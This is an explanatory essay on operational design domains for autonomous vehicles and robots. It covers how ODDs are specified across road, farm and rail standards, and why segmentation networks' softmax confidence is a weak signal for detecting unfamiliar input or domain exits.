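# Operational design domains for autonomous robots, and whether segmentation networks can detect when they leave them

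## What an operational design domain is and what a segmentation network does

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which engineers have designed a robot to operate safely and shown that it does. These conditions cover places, weather, light, traffic and speeds. Many robots interpret their surroundings with a segmentation network, a neural network that gives every pixel of a camera image a class such as road or person. It picks each class from a fixed list, even when no class on the list fits.

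*Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (Williams, De Martini and colleagues, 2024) includes a photograph of a horse standing on a rural road, from the University of Oxford's Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX) project. The segmentation network has no "horse" class, so it labels the animal as something else. According to the paper, the robot may drive forward if the network labels the horse's pixels as a static class. If it labels them as another moving class, the software that tracks road users and predicts their movements starts from the wrong kind of object. The network also fails to label the greenery consistently as either vegetation or terrain, which are separate classes in Cityscapes, a widely used set of labelled street images.

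Whether a robot that meets this horse has left its ODD depends on what its makers wrote into the ODD.

### How engineers write an ODD down

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a taxonomy of driving automation published by the engineering association SAE International. The June 2018 version, reproduced in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". According to an accompanying note, these conditions typically include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics.

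One vehicle can have several features, each with its own ODD. ISO and SAE International (2021), in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, give the example of a traffic-jam feature that does all the driving on a motorway in dense traffic. When the jam clears, the car leaves that feature's ODD and a human has to drive. An ODD can therefore exclude easy driving conditions, such as an open road, if the makers built the feature for something else.

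J3016 defines an ODD as the conditions a system is designed for, without mentioning safety. Roboticists usually include safety. Williams and colleagues, for example, define an ODD as the set of conditions in which a mobile robot's designers intend it to operate safely. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* also requires developers to demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions. If they can't, they may need to narrow those conditions. This stricter definition is more useful for perception, because a network's error rate is unknown in conditions where it hasn't been tested.

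The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (ISO, 2023), sets out what an engineer should specify in an operational design domain, as a tree of attributes under three headings. "Scenery elements" have a fixed position. They include zones, junctions and, most importantly, the drivable area, which ISO divides into type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. "Environmental conditions" cover weather, particulates, illumination and data connectivity. "Dynamic elements" are the things that move, including the vehicle itself.

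Someone writing an ODD may stop at any level of the tree, but each attribute they allow includes everything beneath it. An ODD that allows rainfall without a limit therefore also allows cloudbursts. If the system can handle only light rain (below 2.5 mm per hour in ISO's example), the ODD has to state that limit. Conditions can also depend on one another. In another of ISO's examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather and up to 40 km/h in rain.

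The same headings work for a machine much smaller than a car. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), the British forerunner of the ISO standard, already included low-speed vehicles on pedestrian pathways, with rain measured in millimetres per hour and light in lux. An ODD for a fictional delivery robot might look like the example below, in which all the numbers are invented except ISO's limit for light rain.

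| Heading | Conditions in the ODD |
| --- | --- |
| Scenery elements | Paved footpaths and marked crossings inside a mapped area of 4 km²; slopes up to 8%; no roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Rain below 2.5 mm/h; no snow; at least 400 lux of light; working mobile data link |
| Dynamic elements: others | Pedestrians, wheelchair users, cyclists, dogs on a lead |
| Dynamic elements: the robot | At most 6 km/h on dry ground and 4 km/h in rain |

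A list like this doesn't settle how to treat things it leaves out. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) describes two conventions from OpenODD, a format for ODDs by the standards association ASAM. Anything the author of an ODD does not specify lies outside the ODD in restrictive mode and inside it in permissive mode. A loose horse on the footpath therefore takes the delivery robot out of its ODD only in restrictive mode. Restrictive mode seems more cautious, but it makes perception harder because the robot would have to detect things that nobody thought to name.

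An ODD is a specification, so it doesn't change with the weather. ISO calls the conditions that actually surround the vehicle at a given moment the *current operational domain*. Suppose the delivery robot is driving at 4 km/h through drizzle of 1 mm/h. Its current conditions are inside its ODD. If the rain then strengthens to 5 mm/h, they are outside it.

ISO also defines a *target operational domain*, the conditions in the place where the operator intends to use the robot. For a robot used in a city, these might include a full year of weather, roadworks and street festivals. ISO acknowledges that in practice no ODD will cover everything that can occur in the target domain, so designers should expect the robot to leave its ODD in ordinary use.

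### Farms and railways

Most of this vocabulary was developed for cars and needs adapting for other machines. Felske and colleagues, who work at a subsidiary of the farm-machinery maker CLAAS and at two German universities, argue that road ODDs miss half of what a farm machine does. A combine harvester threshes while it drives, and the threshing also constrains its speed, path and timing. Its surroundings also vary in ways that hardly matter on a road, such as soil condition, crop type and growth stage.

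Their framework combines a structured way of describing the environment with a seven-layer model of scenarios. Six of the layers come from PEGASUS, a method for testing automated cars, and cover features such as road layout, moving objects and weather. The added layer describes the agricultural work. Engineers then check the ODD against the scenarios and revise until the two are complete and consistent. The group demonstrates the framework on constructed examples, which show that a farm ODD can take this form but are not evidence that a tractor operates safely within one.

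Other off-road industries have independently developed partial equivalents of an ODD. Felske and colleagues cite a mining industry requirement that covers dust, lighting and terrain, and a NATO standard on the mobility of ground vehicles. The NATO standard uses the probability that a vehicle can cross a given piece of ground, whereas most ODDs classify conditions as either inside or outside the domain.

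Railways adopted the ODD late, and in a business plan DIN, the German standards institute, called it "new territory" for the sector. The plan led to DIN DKE SPEC 99004, published in May 2025. According to DIN's *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (2025), the standard provides a taxonomy for fully automated trains that covers factors such as environmental and track conditions. It sets no requirements for the ODD of safety functions such as detecting people in a hazardous area, a large omission for anyone interested in perception.

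Its definition is still useful. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that a rail ODD is the operational domain for which engineers have specifically designed a given AI system or a feature of one. It can therefore apply to a single neural network, whereas an ODD in J3016 applies to a driving system. The group, which works at the train manufacturer Alstom, gives an example that involves no vehicle. For a model that looks for defects in photographs of welds, experts limit the brightness of the image, its rotation (30 degrees either way) and how far the piece may sit from its expected position (5 mm). Under the rail specification, one purpose of an ODD is to work out which sensors or data an AI system needs to detect that it has left its expected conditions. This is preparation for later uses, since railways currently use AI only where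 safety does not depend on it, according to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues.

### From image to class

Unlike a limit on rotation or rainfall, a street scene can't be expressed as a single number. The segmentation network that interprets it processes hundreds of thousands of pixels at once. *Learning Distributional Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation* (Williams, 2024) explains how such a network works.

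The image enters as a grid of $H \times W$ pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first part of the network, the encoder, turns it into a coarser grid with a long list of numbers, called features, at each position. The features summarise what the image contains around that position, and the network learns to compute them during training. The second part, the decoder, converts the features back to the full resolution and outputs $K$ raw scores, called logits, for every pixel, one for each class.

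A function called softmax then converts a pixel's scores into probabilities. If $l_k$ is the score for class $k$, the probability of that class is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(l_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(l_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, is normally 1. The pixel receives the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest score.

Take a pixel on the horse's flank and a list of only three classes, with made-up scores:

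| Class | Score | Exponential of the score | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road | 1.0 | 2.7 | 4.2% |
| Vegetation | 2.0 | 7.4 | 11.4% |
| Person | 4.0 | 54.6 | 84.4% |

The network labels the pixel "person". The exponential turns a modest lead in the scores into a large one in the probabilities. A higher temperature reduces that lead without changing the chosen class. At $\tau = 2$, the same scores give 14%, 23% and 63%.

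Softmax probabilities always add up to 100% over the classes on the list, so no probability is left for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of −5, −4 and −2 would give exactly the percentages in the table, although each is much lower than the corresponding score there. The 84% therefore means only that "person" fits better than the other classes, and it could be just as high if "person" fit poorly. This is one reason why softmax confidence can mislead.

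The network learns to produce these scores from images in which people have marked the correct class for each pixel. For each labelled pixel, the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In the example, the penalty would be 0.17 if the pixel belonged to a person and 2.17 if it belonged to vegetation. The procedure then repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total penalty. A standard segmentation network gets no other training, so it is not trained to recognise when an input is unfamiliar.

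The usual tests do not reward it either. Labelled datasets mark pixels as "void" if they belong to no class on the list or if the labellers found them ambiguous, and benchmarks typically ignore these pixels when they score a network. Williams notes that a robot cannot ignore them, because it has to deal with the whole image. One could add an output, class $K+1$, and train it on the void pixels to mean "something else", but a typical network has only the $K$ outputs.

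### What the robot does with the classes

Localisation, working out where the robot is, depends on landmarks that stay in place. Semantic classes separate buildings and poles, which are worth matching against a map, from cars and pedestrians, which will have moved by the next visit. Classes also make maps smaller because, as Williams points out, describing a scene by its classes takes less memory than storing its appearance.

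Planning relies on the classes more directly. A planner (the software that chooses the robot's path) can follow a rule such as "stay on the footpath" or "keep within the lane markings" only after something has identified the footpath or the markings in the image. Obstacle avoidance requires identifying which regions are objects that might move. Often the robot's job also depends on classes, as when it picks apples or searches for people after a disaster. In each case, the software that uses the classes receives one for every pixel and treats a wrong class the same as a right one, unless someone has built in a further signal.

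### Why labels are scarce

The obvious remedy is to label more images, including some with horses, but this is dauntingly slow. According to Williams, labelling and checking a single Cityscapes image took 1.5 hours, so the dataset's 5,000 images took 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person.

The number of combinations of conditions in an ODD also grows quickly. Four kinds of weather, three levels of light and five types of road make sixty combinations. A hundred images of each would be 6,000 images, which would take 9,000 hours to label at the Cityscapes rate. Covering a second country or a different camera would add to that. Rare events, such as a horse in the road, might still be missing. Williams and colleagues consider it intractable to anticipate every possible situation and represent it in the labelled data. Their own labelled SAX images, which they use only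 for testing, number just over 700.

### The two parts of distributional shift

So a robot will eventually encounter images that differ from the labelled ones. This difference between the data a network receives in use and its training data is called distributional shift. Williams classifies the resulting errors by cause.

One cause is an *unknown class*, where the image contains an object, such as the horse, that is not on the list. Every label the network can give the horse is wrong, so no improvement in its accuracy on the listed classes will correct the label. Unless developers add a class for horses and label examples of it, the best possible outcome is for the network to flag those pixels as belonging to none of its classes.

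The other cause is a *known class with an unfamiliar look*, often called covariate shift. Examples are the roadside greenery in the SAX photograph and a crop that changes colour and height between spring and harvest. One of the network's classes is still correct in these cases, and more varied training images would help the network choose it.

The boundary between the two depends partly on how the designer defines the classes. Williams compares a paved city street from Cityscapes with a SAX picture from the New Forest, in southern England, where a vehicle could drive on both the paved road and the unpaved ground beside it. The unpaved ground is a known class with an unfamiliar look if "road" means any surface a vehicle can cross, but an unknown class if "road" means a paved carriageway.

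Williams expects detecting such errors to be easier than preventing them. A detector only has to separate familiar things from unfamiliar ones, whereas an error-free network would also have to tell the unfamiliar things apart from one another. This is a plausible argument about how hard the task is in principle, but it does not show that a network trained only to name classes will also learn to separate the familiar from the unfamiliar.

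Unfamiliar input does not always mean that a robot has left its ODD. Engineers call input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the training data. ISO names horse riders among the vulnerable road users, so an ODD for country roads may well include them and their horses. A horse would then be inside the ODD but still OOD for a network whose list of classes has no horse. A robot can also leave its ODD without encountering unfamiliar input. If the delivery robot strays one street beyond its mapped area, the new street may look just like the last one. The camera image would then not show that the robot had left, though a satellite positioning receiver could.

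## Why a robot's perception must know when it is outside its domain

Before a robot works without supervision, its developers usually write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by documents and test results, that the robot is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The ODD describes that environment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) points out that nobody can assume the guarantees still hold once the system is outside its ODD. For example, tests showing that a delivery robot always stops within half a metre on dry and damp pavement provide no evidence about how it stops on ice.

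Outdoors, conditions can change during a run. Williams lists changing weather, the sun coming out, modified street furniture and moving objects that nobody has seen before. The robot can change too. Hodge and colleagues give the examples of a camera that starts to produce blurred images and a mounting that degrades until it vibrates. New kinds of traffic also appear on ordinary streets over a few years. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, mention electric scooters, which are missing from many datasets. A network trained on those datasets would generally label a scooter rider as a pedestrian, although the rider moves much faster. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) calls ODD exits inevitable for a vehicle in an open environment.

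A network's measured accuracy applies only to images like the ones in the test. Developers collect images from the conditions in the ODD, train the network on some and test it on others. They often make what Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that the data in training, testing and use all come from the same distribution. If a network labels 95% of pixels correctly on test images of a city in daylight, 95% is a reasonable estimate for more images collected in the same way. Developers can't determine from that test whether the network's accuracy on the same streets under snow would be 94% or 40%.

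Together, these premises imply that a robot that leaves its ODD without detecting it is operating without any safety evidence. It may drive well for hours, but its developers have no basis for saying how likely that is. The conclusion also assumes that the ODD has limits the robot can cross, and extending the ODD only moves those limits.

### When the vehicle does not notice

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, examine what happens when a car with both an automated driving system and a remote human operator reaches the boundary of its ODD. If, for example, the car approaches roadworks, which its ODD excludes, it may detect the boundary and either hand control to the operator as planned or start a minimal risk manoeuvre, an action such as a controlled stop that brings it to a safe state. It may also fail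 to detect the boundary and keep driving.

Brettin and colleagues call the resulting state "ADS out of its ODD", where ADS stands for automated driving system. In their hypothetical example, the car can still steer and brake in traffic but can no longer carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car appears to drive normally until a fault occurs, and then whether it stops safely is a matter of luck. They classify the state as fail-unsafe, meaning the system cannot maintain a safe state when a fault occurs. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't estimate how often cars end up in this state.

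The car can carry out the minimal risk manoeuvre at the boundary of its operational design domain (ODD) because it plans the manoeuvre while still inside, so the timing of the alarm matters. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres per second, and if the alarm comes two seconds late, the car may already be well into the roadworks.

Stopping also has risks. Several members of the same group had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged this unsafe under their assumptions because a rear-end collision was likely, even if the car braked no harder than a human driver would. A robot that stops for every unusual shadow could therefore be dangerous, so its perception has to avoid false alarms as well as detect when it has left its domain.

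### What standards and law ask for

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current edition of J3016, imposes no requirements on vehicles, but the higher levels of automation it defines depend on something detecting when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain.

At Level 3, the system drives and a human stands ready to take over. According to the list of roles reproduced in *Level of Driving Automation*, a guide by the law firm Simmons Wavelength, the system determines whether it is about to exceed the limits of its ODD and, if so, asks the human to intervene in good time. It must then be able to keep driving for at least several seconds. At Level 4, nobody has to stand ready, so the system itself must be able to detect that it has left its ODD and reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop.

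SAE International allows a system to operate outside its ODD temporarily while it performs this fallback, so a slightly late alarm is acceptable by definition. Brettin and colleagues' example shows that such an alarm may still be too late in practice, because the system may have lost the ability to stop safely.

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as translated by Brettin and colleagues, requires vehicles with an autonomous driving function to recognise their system limits. When they reach the limits of their defined operating range, they must put themselves into a state that minimises risk.

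ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the system is broken. Abrecht and colleagues at the engineering company Bosch explain its model of how this happens. A triggering condition activates a weakness in a component, which then produces a wrong output that may lead to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. In one of their examples, the trigger is an unfamiliar road sign that requires drivers to stop, and the weakness is that the network was never trained on similar signs. If the network fails to recognise the sign, the car may not stop.

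Developers can list such triggers only if they have thought of them. Clause 11 of the standard therefore requires them to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires them to monitor vehicles in the field to check that risk estimate and find new risks as the world changes. This monitoring informs the manufacturer, but it may not help a car as it approaches an unfamiliar sign. Abrecht and colleagues suggest monitoring for unseen data during operation as one possible mitigation, though in their account the clauses do not require it.

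*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* sets out what developers must show to claim that an automated truck driving between freight hubs poses no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. They must show that the truck correctly classifies the value of each ODD parameter, compares those values with the permitted ones, and recognises an exit. A suggested extension adds that the truck must also carry out the minimal risk manoeuvre. The later steps all depend on the classification. If roadworks are outside the ODD but the truck classifies them as ordinary road, it will not recognise the exit.

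### Leaving the ODD, meeting unfamiliar data and making an error

These arguments are easy to misapply because people often conflate three events: a robot leaving its ODD, its network receiving OOD input, and its network making an error. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates these events and proposes a different kind of monitor for each.

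Engineers set the boundary of the ODD in a specification and can move it by editing that document. Whether an input is OOD depends on which images they collected for training, and whether the network makes an error depends on what it learned from those images. Dario and colleagues call the set of inputs on which a particular network is correct its *model scope*. Nobody can map this set completely, because that would require the right answer for every possible image.

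Hodge and colleagues draw the relationships as nested regions. The largest, $W$, is everything in the world that the system could encounter. It contains the ODD, $C$, which in turn contains $M$, the part of the ODD that the trained model represents adequately. $M$ has gaps, labelled $B$, where the model fails because of its structure or training.

Their example is a traffic sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign lies in $W$ but outside $C$. A rare European sign is inside $C$, but it may fall outside $M$ because too few training images show it. $M$ can also have a gap when the training settings with the best overall score produce a model that happens not to learn one particular sign. More images might help with the rare sign, but the gap calls for changes to the model or its training. For a Level 5 vehicle, which has no ODD limits, $C$ and $W$ would be the same.

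In the diagram, $M$ lies entirely inside the ODD. Dario and colleagues also draw the training distribution inside the ODD in their own diagram, but they acknowledge that this is a choice and that in theory the two regions are unrelated. For example, they wanted to train a network to find runways in images taken during landing, and defined the ODD mainly by a cone of permitted aircraft positions and angles. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, were inside that cone. They removed the rest, which showed conditions outside the ODD.

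A robot can be outside its operational design domain while its network works normally. Suppose a delivery robot has a rain limit because its wheels slip, but its network's training images include downpours. In rain above the limit, the network may label every pixel correctly even though the robot shouldn't be driving.

| Situation | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Network correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
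| Common European sign in daylight | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Rare European sign with few training images | Yes | Barely | Perhaps not |
| European sign that the network failed to learn | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chinese sign | No | No | Probably not |
| Delivery robot in heavy rain, trained on downpours | No | Yes | Usually |

Some errors are harmless. If the network in Abrecht and colleagues' example mistakes the unfamiliar sign for another sign that requires stopping, the car stops anyway. A network can also label unfamiliar input correctly, which machine-learning researchers call generalisation.

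Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) broadly, to cover the Chinese sign, the rare sign and the gaps in the model, and they rely on OOD detection to recognise ODD exits. Dario and colleagues prefer narrower terms, and their distinction is more useful for the question of what a segmentation network can detect. They argue that a monitor that uses a network's internal features or outputs can't distinguish unusual input from a poor interpretation of normal input, so they classify it as an error detector.

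A segmentation network's uncertainty scores also come from its features or outputs. At best, such a score indicates that the network is likely to be wrong. In the heavy rain described above, even a perfectly accurate score would stay low because the network's labels are correct, so the robot would need another way to detect that it had left its ODD.

### Can simpler sensors watch the ODD?

One objection to this argument is that if the ODD is a list of conditions, a geofence, a clock and a rain sensor could check them without the network.

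Simple sensors can check many operating conditions, and some, such as temperature, they measure better than a segmentation network would. The fictional delivery robot can check its mapped area with satellite positioning, the slope with a tilt sensor, the rain with a rain gauge and the light with a light meter. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify monitors that apply fixed rules to such measurements. Ryan and McDermid accept in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that simple sensor checks work for physical components with a known safe range, such as a range of temperatures.

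But the delivery robot's ODD also excludes roadworks and dogs off the lead, and no simple sensor can detect either. A map may show planned roadworks, but not a trench that someone dug this morning. To notice the trench, the robot has to interpret a camera image or similar data. But nobody has tested the network in a scene full of barriers, mud and temporary signs, so the robot depends on the network to recognise conditions in which the network itself may be unreliable.

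The runway study has a similar blind spot. Its written ODD required clear daylight and no fog or rain, but the dataset recorded little beyond each aircraft's position and angles and an estimated time of day, so the ODD monitor checked only whether the aircraft was inside the permitted cone. Dario and colleagues then altered the 2,212 synthetic test images with fog, two kinds of blur, noise and changes of brightness, at three strengths each. The recorded positions stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect any of the alterations. Because they designed the test this way, it doesn't measure how often such blind spots occur. A visibility sensor would detect real fog, but not a camera that had gone out of focus.

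Simple sensors also can't detect unfamiliar input inside the ODD. A robot can pass every check of place, time and weather while its network mislabels an unfamiliar object, such as a horse.

So simple sensors can do part of the job, but the segmentation network or a separate algorithm still has to judge whether the robot is interpreting its images reliably. Hodge and colleagues distinguish *filters*, which are detectors built into the model, from *wrappers*, which are separate algorithms around it. A filter is efficient because only one algorithm has to run, but its performance depends closely on the model's. A wrapper makes independent predictions, but developers often have to build it for a specific model. The safety argument establishes that the robot needs such a detector, but not that either kind works.

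### The written domain and the network's own

A more fundamental objection is that people write an ODD in terms that make sense to them, such as fog, junctions and pedestrians, while a network processes arrays of numbers. Ryan and McDermid argue that fog and rain, which are hard for human drivers, need not be equally hard for an image classifier, and that a network can fail on something that would never confuse a person. In one of their examples, a widely used object detector, YOLOv5, identifies street art on the side of a building as a bus. An ODD that permits "urban streets in daylight" would include that building.

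A more detailed ODD would solve only part of this problem. Abrecht and colleagues argue that an ODD can only describe the world coarsely, because colours, textures and lighting can combine in practically infinite ways at the pixel level. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes replacing tree-like descriptions with more general structures that capture how things in a scene relate to one another. These might describe a junction better, but they still wouldn't show which paintings a particular network would classify as a bus.

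Ryan and McDermid recommend starting with the human-written domain and then examining the trained network to find where it fails. Engineers would use these gaps to refine the description, choose protective measures and build better detectors. They would retrain the network only if a gap posed a severe risk that they couldn't manage better another way, partly because retraining may change the network's domain and force them to revise the safety measures they built around it.

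This is a position paper without experiments, and Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible the approach is, which would require translating a network's internal representation into terms a safety engineer can use. Still, their criticism strengthens the case for detecting unreliable perception, because staying inside the written ODD isn't enough if it doesn't match the conditions the network can handle. The criticism also implies that a network's uncertainty would be a poor guide to whether the robot is still inside the written ODD.

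A proposal from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tries to derive the domain from recorded data. In the method of Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, each recorded operating state becomes a point, with one coordinate for each parameter, such as speed or altitude. Each point $i$ gives nearby states an affinity between 0 and 1. With a single parameter, this is

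$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the recorded value and $\sigma_i$ sets how far its influence reaches. The method then combines the affinities from all $N$ points:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

A state belongs to the ODD if its combined affinity reaches a threshold. Suppose a robot's log contains only the speeds 4 and 5 km/h, and $\sigma_i$ is 1 km/h for both. A speed of 4.5 km/h gets an affinity of 0.88 from each point and 0.99 in total. A speed of 8 km/h gets only 0.01 in total. With a threshold of 0.9, 4.5 km/h is inside the ODD and 8 km/h is outside. In the actual method, the spacing of the data determines $\sigma_i$. Engineers use held-out records to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of valid states. If they also have examples of forbidden states, the method narrows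 the influence of nearby points until those examples fall outside.

Christensen and colleagues tested this method on two versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical manoeuvres (622,110 recorded states) and one for horizontal manoeuvres (385,925). They knew the true ODD, so they could check the method's answers on a million test states for each version. More than 99% of the states that the method accepted were inside the true ODD. But at a threshold meant to exclude 10% of valid recorded states, it accepted only 59% of the valid test states for the vertical version and 46% for the horizontal one. The recorded data did not cover large parts of the true ODD, and the method treats conditions missing from the data as outside. As a monitor, it would rarely miss an exit in a test like this one, but it would raise many false alarms.

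Christensen and colleagues stress that the method finds where data is dense, which may differ from where operation is safe. If the log contains dangerous conditions that nobody has marked as forbidden, the method includes them in the ODD. They have not tested the method under distributional shift, and they present it as a supplement to expert judgement.

It doesn't resolve Ryan and McDermid's objection either. The method works on a few measured quantities rather than images, and defines the ODD without information about a network's errors. Engineers still have to examine a segmentation network to find out where it fails.

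## How a network's doubt is scored, and why the simplest score misleads

Engineers can find a network's errors on labelled test images, but a robot at work has no correct labels to check the network's output against. It needs indirect evidence of error, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*. One kind is an uncertainty score, a number for each pixel that should be high where the network is likely to be wrong. The robot treats a pixel as uncertain if its score exceeds a chosen threshold.

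The simplest score uses only the probabilities that the network already computes. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, the score is

$$u = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

If a network gives a pixel's top class a probability of 84%, the pixel's doubt score is 0.16. Hendrycks and Gimpel made this top probability, the *maximum softmax probability*, the standard point of comparison in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They also cautioned that it is a misleading measure of confidence on its own.

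### How a weak match becomes 93%

The network of Williams and colleagues computes a prototype for each class, which is the average feature of the labelled pixels in that class. It then compares a new pixel's feature with every prototype by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The network feeds these similarities into softmax as scores, with a temperature of 0.07.

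Suppose a pixel on the horse has similarities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0 to three classes:

| Class | Similarity | Similarity / 0.07 | Exponential | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 0.30 | 4.29 | 72.7 | 93.3% |
| Vegetation | 0.10 | 1.43 | 4.2 | 5.4% |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.3% |

A similarity of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees, much closer to a right angle than to a match. The pixel hardly resembles a person, but it resembles the other classes even less, so "person" gets 93%. A pixel with similarities of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.65 would get the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between the similarities. Both pixels get an uncertainty score of 0.07, although only the second looks like a person.

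Raising the temperature to 1 would lower the first pixel's top probability to 39%, but even a perfect match, with similarities of 1, 0 and 0, would get only 58%. The low temperature allows good matches to get a high probability, but it also gives a high probability to some poor ones.

Softmax discards the useful number here, 0.30. Williams and colleagues keep it by adding a "no known class" score during training, but standard segmentation networks have no such score.

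The maximum softmax probability can still help detect unfamiliar input, which often resembles several classes about equally and so keeps the lead of the top class small. But unfamiliar input can also score high. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified about 4,000 of them as a digit with a probability of at least 95%.

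Raising the temperature to 3 and rejecting everything below 60% filtered out many of the clothing pictures without losing performance on digits. So the raw scores did contain some evidence that the pictures were unfamiliar. A robot's developers, however, would have to choose the temperature and cut-off before they knew what the robot would encounter. ODIN, a published method that relies on a raised temperature, needs unfamiliar images for tuning. In *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, Angus, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) regard tuning on such images as an advantage to consider when comparing ODIN with other methods.

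### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that very strange input can produce high confidence in a common type of network. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The theorem applies to classifiers built from ReLUs and linear operations such as convolutions, including those with the usual kinds of pooling.

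Such a network divides the space of all possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within a region, each raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing factor $\alpha$. The scaled input travels outwards in a straight line. It can't return to a region it has left, because the regions are convex, so it eventually stays in one region for good. From then on, the raw score of class $k$ is

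$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \,\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. The lead of the top class therefore grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and softmax turns it into a probability that approaches 100%. With two classes and a lead of $0.1\alpha$, the top class gets 73% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.3% at $\alpha = 50$. Dividing the scores by a fixed temperature only postpones this.

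The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same $v_k$ within a region, since the lead between them would then stop growing. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak assumption for a normally trained network. More seriously, the theorem requires input values that can grow without limit, whereas a pixel has a maximum brightness. They therefore tested four image classifiers. They scaled up random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident, then moved the values back into the valid range for images. Each classifier still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of these images.

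So valid images can trigger the problem, but these were harsh noise patterns. An image of a horse on a road has ordinary pixel values, and the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the cosine similarities above, because they can't exceed 1.

Hein and colleagues also show that high confidence on strange input doesn't come from softmax alone. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each raw score is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. Far from all of them, every score approaches zero, so softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$. Confidence is low there because the scores are nearly equal, whereas in a ReLU network they generally move apart on such input.

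### Can any method learn to detect the unfamiliar?

A better score might solve this. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied the more general question of when any detection method can come with a guarantee. In their setting, a learning algorithm trains only on labelled familiar data, then has to separate familiar from unfamiliar data in a mixture of the two. They call detection *learnable* if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the best available detector as the training set grows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions that the theory allows.

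Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that if the theory allows every possible pair, detection is not learnable for any set of candidate detectors in which at least two flag different inputs. The cause is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar scenes. Suppose the same patch of grey gravel can occur in both. The best detector accepts the patch if unfamiliar scenes are rare and flags it if they are common, but the training data doesn't show how common they are.

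Even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, a reliable detector isn't guaranteed to be learnable. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result, which applies when the candidate detectors have a finite VC dimension (a measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is), there is no upper limit on how many inputs a candidate may accept as familiar, and every input has at least one candidate that flags it as unfamiliar. Neural networks usually have a finite VC dimension, which guarantees learnability in ordinary supervised learning but not here. Any finite training set leaves gaps, and developers can't tell from the training data whether an image that falls in a gap is unfamiliar or is a familiar one they happened not to collect.

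The guarantee holds again if there are only finitely many possible inputs and the candidates are rich enough. Digital images meet the first condition in theory, but not in any practical sense. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels has 300 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are about $10^{722}$ possible patches. To be rich enough in the simplest case, with a single familiar class, the candidates must include nearly every possible way of dividing the inputs into familiar and unfamiliar.

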